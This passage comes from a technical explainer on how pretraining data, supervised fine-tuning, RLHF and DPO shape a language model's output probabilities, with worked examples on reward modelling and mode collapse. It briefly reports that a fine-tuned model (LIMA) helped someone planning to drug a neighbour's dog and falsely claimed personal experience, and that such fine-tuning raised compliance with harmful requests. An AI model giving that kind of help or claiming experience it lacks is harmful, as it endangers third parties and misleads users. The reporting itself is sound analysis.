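The web pages in the main pretraining stage are also a skewed sample. To choose among them, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise good text. Their examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations and the answers people gave on Reddit. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. This gives more weight to pages that resemble the conversations, though it doesn't add the conversations to the training data. The moon-landing prompt is a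 request for a simple explanation, so it is close to the text the classifier was trained to score highly.

Ettinger and colleagues trained two intermediate versions on the same total number of tokens, one with the instruction data and reasoning traces and one without. The version with them scored higher in every group of base-model tests, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8. The largest difference was in mathematics, where it scored 48.7 compared with 43.1. A developer therefore has a reason to include this data even in a model that will never become a chat model.

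Another of their experiments shows how late training data changes what a base model writes. They added conversations to midtraining with the chat template's special tokens left in. The resulting base model consistently wrote these tokens in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. For the final mix, Ettinger and colleagues removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines. Olmo 3's base model has therefore already seen many answers that follow a bare request and a blank line.

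The practice predates Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its previous models, describes a specialised data mix that the developers introduced late in pretraining and that improved many test scores. Olmo 3 reuses a collection of instruction tasks from that mix. Both reports come from one developer, so they don't show what other developers do. The developers of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 released their models without the full training data, so it is hard to tell how much training their base models had in answering requests.

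Some base models have already been trained to respond to requests, which affects comparisons with post-trained models. GPT-3 had almost none of the deliberate training to respond that InstructGPT received, so comparing the two captures nearly all of that training's effect. Olmo 3's base model has already had a good deal of such training, so comparing it with the chat version understates the total effect. We don't know by how much, because the midtraining experiments measured test scores, not how often the model answered a bare request.

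Researchers can get closer to the older comparison by using a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before midtraining. But even Olmo 3's early checkpoints learned from web pages that the classifier had selected, and giving the base model a template or worked examples during a test makes it more like an assistant again. Olmo 3 RL-Zero's reasoning is also not evidence of what reinforcement learning can draw out of web text alone. Reinforcement learning was its only post-training, but Ettinger and colleagues included the reasoning traces in midtraining partly to prepare for it.

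## How training on demonstrations changes the probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations in the chat template with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, but developers usually count the loss on the response tokens only. For a response of T tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

L = −(1/T) × [ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

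Here x is the request with its markers, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response. The request affects every prediction, but the model is not trained to predict the request itself. In longer conversations, according to Lambert, some developers compute the loss on all of the assistant's replies, while others use only the last reply.

The final token, y_T, marks the end of the assistant's turn. Each demonstration raises this token's probability after the finished answer and lowers it at every earlier position, where a different token came next. Base models already have a token that marks the end of a document, but *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new end-of-turn token so that it would carry no other meaning from pretraining.

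Lambert suggests an exercise that shows this change during training. Before training on demonstrations, a base model with 1 billion parameters rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

Stopping at the right place does much to make a response usable. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the probabilities of a base model, Llama 2 7B, with three handwritten rules and no training. The rules made the end token more likely as the response grew longer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should". On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the adjusted model's answers 24.4 per cent of the time over those of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, compared with 2.4 per cent for the plain base model. The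 figure fell to 10.4 per cent without the end-token rule, and removing either of the other rules lowered it less.

### One demonstration

A model computes a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. We again treat the four continuations of the moon-landing prompt as single tokens. A training step that lowers the loss on a demonstration of the child's answer raises that answer's score by the step size times (1 − its probability), and lowers every other continuation's score by the step size times that continuation's probability. The table uses a step size of 1.

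| Continuation | Probability before | First change in score | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Answer fit for a child | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Answer pitched at adults | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Surrounding web-page text | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The first step cuts the loss on the demonstration from 1.61 to 0.81 nats. The second step raises the score of the child's answer by only 0.56, because its probability is already 0.44. The changes get smaller as that probability approaches 1.

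Real training takes much smaller steps and spreads them over many demonstrations. Lambert writes that the learning rate, which controls the step size, is usually a tenth to a hundredth of the rate in pretraining. Each step also changes parameters that the model uses for every request, so a demonstration about the moon landing can make answers to other questions slightly more likely.

### Copying the demonstrators

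Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who answer the moon-landing request write for a child and 20 per cent write for an adult. Once the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, training on more of their demonstrations has no further effect on average, because four out of every five demonstrations raise the score of the answer for a child by 0.20 each and the fifth lowers it by 0.80. The average loss is then 0.50 nats, compared with 0.73 for a model that gave the answer for a child a probability of 0.97 and the answer for an adult 0.03.

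Fine-tuning matches frequencies as pretraining does, but the frequencies now come from the demonstrators' answers. No demonstrator answers a prompt with a list of further prompts, so the best fit gives such lists zero probability. The split between the two kinds of answer remains only if the demonstrations contain it.

Most datasets have one response for each prompt, so the loss on a prompt keeps falling until the model gives that response all of the probability. Going through the data repeatedly pushes the model in this direction, and Zhou and colleagues ran 15 passes. The model can still spread probability across several responses to a new prompt if the training responses to similar prompts differ, and if it generalises from the whole set instead of memorising each pair.

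Zhou and colleagues found that as training went on, their model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out answers that people had written on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of the model's own answers, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. The researchers therefore ignored the held-out loss and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

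If one or two language models act as teachers and write all the demonstrations, the new model learns to match their frequencies, which their own post-training may already have narrowed. Sampling settings can narrow the data further. Suppose a teacher reproduces the 80/20 split exactly, but the developers sample its answers at a temperature of 0.6. If we treat each kind of answer as a single token, about 91 per cent of the demonstrations will be for a child, and the new model will learn a 91/9 split.

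Developers may also want narrow demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues collected varied prompts but responses in a uniform style. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. They also wrote 200 responses themselves in a consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

### How few demonstrations are enough

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from early 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time, but preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57 per cent of the time. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

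The first version of LIMA had no conversations in its training data, and 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and trained again from the base model, 1 of 46 replies failed. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which formats to use with users.

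Hewitt and colleagues then removed the requests from LIMA's training data and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the responses alone, each after an empty user's turn. The resulting model still answered requests, although the training had never paired them with responses. The AlpacaEval judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained on complete demonstrations 43.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. An early OLMo model reached 43.7 per cent, up from 4.7 per cent before fine-tuning. Its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so such data probably does not explain the result.

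Another test by Hewitt and colleagues suggests why this works. They checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to a request than to a response written for a different request. The base version of Llama 2 did so 80.4 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 77.4 per cent. The base model could already match responses to requests about as well as the fine-tuned one, but answers of any kind were too improbable to appear.

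In the moon-landing example, suppose that training on responses alone makes all answer-like text 20 times as likely relative to everything else. The combined probability of the two kinds of answer then rises from 0.40 to about 0.93. An answer about baking gets the same boost but remains very unlikely, because it started with almost no probability after this prompt. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes even the marker for the user's turn during training, and its models can still follow instructions.

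Even demonstrations of one narrow task can have this effect. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem with its title. When asked how the US states got their names, the model answered in ordinary prose, and its win rate on AlpacaEval was about 23 per cent. Training on 1,000 school mathematics problems worked about as well. But after training on 1,000 chess games, the model answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves. Training can make such an opening so likely that the model produces it whatever the request.

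### When small sets fall short

Evaluators can prefer a fluent, well-organised answer even when the model that wrote it is no better at the underlying task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B, after training on LIMA's data, solved 5.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 3.7 per cent for the base model and 23.0 per cent for Meta's own chat version. Meta's version had also gone through RLHF, so the number of demonstrations can't explain the whole gap.

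Training on LIMA's data raised the model's harm score on requests for harmful help from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00. Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations had prompts with some degree of toxicity or malevolence, which the responses partly or fully refused. Nearly all the others showed an assistant doing what the user asked, so the training probably made compliance more likely in general.

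*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separates the two kinds of improvement. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples of a task, but accuracy on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with more data, roughly as a power law. Later results from individual tasks also show gains well beyond the first thousand examples:

- On a test of learning from documents in the prompt, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a score of 13.7 before training, 20.2 after 1,000 examples and 22.8 after 9,625, with no levelling off.
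- In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of problems that a software-engineering agent resolved rose from 6.2 to 57.8 per cent as the training set grew to 60,000 examples. The gains began to flatten after 48,000.
- On questions about physical fields in *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a model scored 4.06 after 900 examples and 45.90 after 2,250. Doubling the data to 4,500 helped on the kinds of task in the training set, but the score on other tasks fell from 25.83 to 16.17.

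Choosing training examples more carefully does not always make up for having few of them. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) finds a difference of only about 1 per cent on competition mathematics between training on examples chosen for their similarity to the test questions and training on examples chosen at random.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both sets of findings on one scale. They searched for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any compressed prompt, training data or new parameters as part of the program. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored below 30 per cent, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer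 programs added little. They used a version of Olmo 3 saved before midtraining, so the instruction data added at that stage did not contribute to these results.

A little information can therefore bring out most of the performance a pretrained model can easily reach, while further gains may take far more. Practical advice has also moved toward larger datasets. Lambert says about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT's release, but he now suggests around a million prompts as a base for the later stages of post-training. He still thinks small, focused datasets can work well for chat alone.

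### What a demonstration leaves out

In the worked example, the list of prompts lost the most probability because it was the most likely alternative, regardless of its quality. If the adult's answer and a dangerous falsehood had both started at 0.20, one step would have lowered both to 0.16. A demonstrator may think the adult's answer is nearly as good as the child's and the falsehood far worse, but the loss doesn't include that judgment.

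The training loss treats an arithmetic mistake in a demonstration like any other text, so it trains the model to repeat the mistake. It also trains the model to write as a person would, even when what a person would say is false coming from a language model. One of LIMA's test prompts came from someone who planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog. The model's response began, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", and went on to describe the drug's effects. The answer is harmful and claims experience that no language model has, even though Zhou and colleagues had filtered first-person answers out of their Stack Exchange data.

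Demonstrations also give a model little training in recovering from its own mistakes, because every prediction in training follows the demonstrator's text. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a partly adapted base model correctly calculated the costs of three kinds of pastry as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694 and repeated the wrong total in its conclusion. A demonstration with the right total doesn't show anyone noticing such an error. Developers can write demonstrations of mistakes and corrections, but they have to guess which mistakes the model will make.

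This helps explain why a model can sometimes solve a problem and still be unreliable. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* finds that models fine-tuned on small sets might solve as many of the hard problems as DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, given enough attempts. Their main weakness was instability over long stretches of reasoning.

When a model rarely succeeds after training on demonstrations, training on its own attempts can make it succeed more often. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 correct solutions to one hard competition problem, all written by a larger model. The smaller model then solved the problem in only 7 of 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own attempts, raised its accuracy on the problem to 80 per cent in 50 steps. The demonstrations had made correct solutions just common enough for reinforcement learning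 to reward them.

Another method, on-policy distillation, keeps the token-by-token signal of a demonstration but applies it to text that the student model wrote. A teacher model supplies the target probabilities at each position, including positions after a mistake by the student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher is a copy of the student with a correct solution added to its prompt. That solution usually comes from the student's own successful attempts, so it tends to be one the student often produces. The teacher then gives higher probabilities to text that resembles it.

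Nicolicioiu and colleagues proved that this feedback can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct solutions when one was more likely to begin with. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt at each graph, but further attempts solved few more graphs. It failed completely on graphs where some of the usual routes were blocked.

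## How preference signals change the probabilities

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons show developers which of two answers people prefer and roughly by how much. For example, 73 per cent of raters might choose the child's answer to the moon-landing request over the adult's.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a number, its reward r, and assumes that the chance of raters preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

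P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the chance that raters choose A is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Conversely, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A.

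To train a reward model, developers adjust a network until this formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability, which has the same form as the loss on a token in pretraining.

Suppose the reward model scores the child's answer 2, the adult's answer 1, and a list of more prompts and surrounding web-page text −1 each. Raters should then choose the child's answer over the adult's 73 per cent of the time, choose the adult's answer over the list 88 per cent of the time, and split evenly between the list and the page text.

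A single number per response leaves out some of what raters know. A 55/45 split between two answers could mean that 55 per cent of people strongly prefer the first, or that everyone slightly prefers it. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same difference in reward in both cases.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

A model trained only to maximise its average reward would do best by always writing the child's answer. In the usual RLHF objective, developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

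J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. Some papers define β inversely, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty.

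We can find the best possible model exactly. Take each reference probability, multiply it by e^(r(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

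J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only distribution that maximises the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this argument to recast reward maximisation as distribution matching, in which training moves the model toward π*.

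The table applies the formula to an invented model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. We again treat each kind of continuation as a single response.

| Continuation | After fine-tuning | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fit for a child | 0.60 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.991 |
| Answer pitched at adults | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| More prompts | 0.05 | −1 | 0.003 | 0.0000005 |
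| Surrounding web-page text | 0.05 | −1 | 0.003 | 0.0000005 |

At β = 1, the child's answer gets a weight of 0.60 × e² = 4.43, the adult's gets 0.30 × e = 0.82, and the other two get 0.02 each. The weights total 5.29, so the optimal policy gives the child's answer a probability of 4.43 / 5.29 = 0.84. This policy scores 1.67 on the objective, compared with 1.40 for the unchanged model and 1.49 for always writing the child's answer. Always writing the child's answer gets the full reward of 2, minus a penalty of 0.51 for never writing the others.

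### How a small majority grows

When we compare two responses under the optimum, Z cancels:

ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β. When β is small, even a small difference in reward changes the odds by a large factor.

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters split 55/45 between them, the difference in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. At β = 1, the optimal model writes the first answer 55 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' split. This rises to 69 per cent at β = 0.25 and 98 per cent at β = 0.05, where the answer that 45 per cent of raters preferred appears in fewer than one response in fifty.

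Without a KL penalty, RLHF moves all the probability to the response the majority prefers, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a 51/49 split, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result, under the name "preference collapse". *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a proof that even with the penalty, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when groups of people disagree.

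Whether this amplification is a fault depends on the question. If 55 per cent of raters pick the correct sum and 45 per cent pick a wrong one, the model should not give the wrong sum 45 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* therefore proposes matching the raters' preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Neither the reward nor β identifies these prompts, so the standard objective treats divided opinion like a noisy measurement of the truth.

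The same arithmetic applies to wording. Suppose two versions of the child's answer differ in reward by 0.10, so that raters would choose the higher-reward one only 52.5 per cent of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of that version over the other by about 7. A slight preference among raters for familiar phrases, discussed in a later section, could therefore have a large effect on what a model writes.

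*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a remedy that controls the two parts of the KL penalty separately. The negative of the KL divergence equals the entropy of the model in training plus the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to that model's responses. The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. The standard penalty scales both terms by a single β. Giving each term its own strength lets a developer keep more variety without also pulling the model harder toward the reference.

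### When several answers earn the same reward

If two responses have the same reward, the last term in the log-odds formula is zero, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. If raters had liked the child's and the adult's answers equally, the child's would have stayed twice as likely as the adult's. As β fell toward zero, their probabilities would have approached 0.67 and 0.33, while those of the lists and the page text approached zero.

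This case matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong one 0. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. In his example, a base model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. The filtered model gives the correct outputs 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Of all the distributions that produce only correct outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

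With these rewards, developers can also calculate in advance which β gives a chosen success rate at the optimum. For 90 per cent correct answers, β must be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. A model that is already right 90 per cent of the time needs no training to reach that target. Two experiments with the same β but different starting models may therefore have quite different success rates at the optimum.

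In theory, reinforcement learning on correct answers should remove errors without changing the mix of correct solutions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues judge self-distillation by this standard. In practice, as Dymetman notes, models trained on verifiable rewards often lose variety. They become more accurate on a single attempt, but given many attempts at each problem, they sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model.

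### How DPO uses the same target

DPO follows from the formula for the optimum. If a model is optimal for some set of rewards, those rewards must equal β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus β ln Z, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Researchers call the first part the implicit reward. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences, the part with Z cancels, and we can write the raters' choices in terms of the language model itself:

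P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

m = β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

DPO adjusts the language model until this formula gives a high probability to the recorded choices, without sampling new responses during training. For a 55/45 preference, the average loss is lowest when m is 0.20. At β = 0.05, that requires odds 55 times as high as the reference model's, the same as in RLHF.

The two methods share this target only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the pairs cover the responses that matter, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. In practice, any of these conditions can fail in DPO training.

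One problem is that m depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose the child's answer is preferred and the adult's is rejected, with starting probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. Training that moves these probabilities to 0.72 and 0.18 gives the same loss on this pair as training that moves them to 0.30 and 0.075. In the second case, the preferred answer has lost half its probability, and the total probability of all other answers besides these two has risen from 0.10 to 0.625.

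A DPO step can make the preferred answer less likely, because the network computes the probabilities of both answers from the same parameters. Two answers about the moon landing may share most of their words, so a change that makes the rejected answer less likely can do the same to the preferred one. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. If each kind of continuation had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, so the preferred answer would always become more likely.

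If raters always choose A, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite m is best and β no longer sets a stopping point. This is common because preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair. Olmo 3's preference data is built so that the larger model's response is the preferred one. A reward model trained on the same pairs has no finite optimum either, but once developers stop training it, its rewards are finite and the KL penalty can counteract them.

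The reference model also limits DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the implicit reward is undefined for responses that the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated for those it gives very low probability. Plain admissions of ignorance, which people rarely write, could have very low probability if the demonstrations contained few of them.

### Does the objective itself call for one answer?

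In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual settings tend to specify a target distribution with only one dominant peak. The target is the distribution the model would have if training worked perfectly. They call it multimodal, or many-peaked, if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. Many other explanations of lost variety blame imperfect training, such as too little exploration of alternative answers.

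GX-Chen and colleagues consider two situations. In the first, rewards differ and the penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one with the same probability under the reference model. In the second, rewards are equal, but the reference model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than another. The optimum keeps that imbalance whatever the value of β.

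Only the first situation creates a new imbalance. In the second, the imbalance existed before reinforcement learning began, and the objective does not correct it. "Designed to mode collapse" is a fair description of a tiny β with graded rewards, but it is rather strong for an objective that leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a response has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1 but is about a seventh as likely under the reference model. They calculate that the two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. The lower-reward response is more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. Only a narrow range of β gives both a substantial share of the probability.

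Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. In an appendix whose heading claims that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, they derive the same optimum and note that e^(r(y)/β) is always positive. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, so it can't become completely deterministic.

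Both results are correct because "collapse" has two meanings here. Juneja and colleagues' proof rules out a probability of exactly zero but sets no useful minimum above it. In the worked example at β = 0.25, a list of more prompts has a probability of about one in two million, which satisfies their theorem, but a user would almost certainly never see such a list. A response that is 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival also satisfies the theorem. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses as the penalty shrinks.

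GX-Chen and colleagues also tested their account on a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward as long as the format was right. They repeated the training at a range of penalty strengths, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model already favoured.

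The formula for the optimum can't explain all of these results. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio, so a strong initial preference for 1 would explain the runs that ended on 1. But any run that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum because something in the training process pushed it further than the objective required.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus to the reward of every response above a quality threshold. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference among those responses. In the worked example, if both answers were above the threshold, the reward for the adult's answer would be 2 (the reward for the child's answer) plus β × ln(0.60/0.30), and the two answers would be equally likely at the optimum. With this change, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often in many of the runs on the number task. This shows that the model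 could represent an even split and that training could find one when that was the target.

The method did less for variety in open-ended chat. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of response. After training on real user requests, the average was 3.96 with a standard algorithm and 4.14 or 4.62 with the new method, depending on the form of the penalty. These averages have standard errors of about 0.25. A separate measure of variety, based on meaning, fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 or lower with every method, including the new one.

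### How training can narrow more than its target

Without a KL penalty, the equal-reward case has no unique optimum. Dymetman points out that a model that always writes the same correct solution gets an average reward of 1, as does one that spreads its probability over a thousand correct solutions. Both score equally under the objective, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. This matters in practice because some developers of reasoning models now drop the penalty.

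Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse that path in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume each possible answer has its own score, which training changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. An answer the model writes more often therefore gets a larger update, even when its reward is no higher.

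We can apply their equation to the fine-tuned model in the worked example, with a reward of 1 for both answers and 0 for everything else. The average reward is 0.90, so the reward for either answer is 0.10 above average. The score of the child's answer rises at a rate of 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the score of the adult's answer at 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The child's answer starts out twice as likely as the adult's. It is about 6 times as likely when errors have fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and about 25 times as likely when they reach 0.1 per cent. The updates shrink as errors disappear, so the imbalance grows more and more slowly, but nothing in the equation reverses it.

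It is unclear how general this result is. Sinha and colleagues give a different rule in their abstract: the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes only with the difference in their rewards, so equally rewarded answers would keep their ratio. The theorem's rule is correct for plain gradient ascent on separate scores, while the abstract's rule would hold for a method that divided each update by the answer's probability. The feedback therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

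Adding a KL penalty changes the objective from expected reward to one whose optimum, derived above, preserves the old ratio. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but only if the objective remains expected reward, so it doesn't apply here. In one example, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a simple model on 100 possible actions with two equally rewarded regions, one of which the starting model slightly favoured. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of its group, the model kept both regions at every non-zero penalty strength they tried.

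Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a grid with four equally good regions. The model put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared among the samples, the model covered all four. This supports their claim that frequent outcomes gain more probability than their rewards justify, although a grid is a much simpler problem than writing text.

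#### The direction of the KL divergence

Another explanation is that pretraining and RLHF measure the distance to their targets differently. Pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), where p is the data distribution and q is the model. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model and π* is the target. If the target gives two answers a probability of 0.50 each and the model drops one completely, the forward divergence is infinite, while the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

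*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL on these grounds and proposes an approximation to forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the choice between the two matters only when a model is too inflexible to match the target. A flexible model that fully minimises either divergence ends up at the same distribution. They also found that replacing the KL penalty in the reward objective with its forward version did not prevent collapse, though this differs from training toward the same target with forward KL.

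The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a language model can match the target. Dymetman thinks it often can't. Writing one memorised solution is easy for a network that predicts one token at a time, because it only has to favour the right token at each step. But to reproduce the filtered model, it must adjust its probabilities wherever solutions branch, according to how likely each branch is to end in a correct answer.

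When β is small, concentrating probability on fewer solutions scores higher under the objective if spreading it leads to even a few more errors. With two equally likely correct answers, dropping one lowers the objective by β × 0.69. At β = 0.05, that is about 0.035, so dropping an answer raises the objective overall if it increases the success rate by more than about 3.5 percentage points. At β = 0.001, a gain of less than a tenth of a point is enough. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise finds that the reward term dominates the training signal as β falls, reducing variety even when the target itself is diverse.

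Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. His model's probabilities for the last token depend only on the middle token, so it can't represent the filtered model. Training put 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined at β = 0.2, and on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

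The model's limits only partly explain the collapse. It could sample its first token at random and then copy it twice, which would always be correct and would keep three sequences. This policy stays closer to the base model than writing 000 every time, so it scores higher on the objective, but training still ended at 000. Dymetman also tried a model that could use both earlier tokens and so could represent the target exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small.

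### From an ideal optimum to a trained network

The formula for π* describes where training would end with unlimited time, a fully flexible model and accurate rewards. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence. A model that stops training early may keep more variety than its target has, although the toy models above kept less. We therefore can't use β alone to predict how varied a particular chat model will be.

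The formula also uses the rewards as given, even when they are wrong. If a reward model mistakenly scores one answer 0.20 higher than an equally good one, the optimum at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds over the other by 55. The same would happen if people really preferred it 55% of the time, so we can't tell from the formula whether the gap reflects an error or a real preference.

Finally, the derivation treats every prompt separately. It gives the best distribution for the moon-landing request regardless of how training affects requests for poems or mathematical proofs. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewards on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training on one side of a cultural disagreement also shifted models' answers on topics excluded from the training data.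 The formula doesn't predict whether such a shift will happen or how large it will be.

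## Tests with human raters

Finding out whether people prefer a post-trained model takes an experiment, because the reward formula shows only what the training favours. The best known is the InstructGPT experiment by Ouyang and colleagues. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which outputs were better. The contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked outputs to train the reward model, and judged the finished models.

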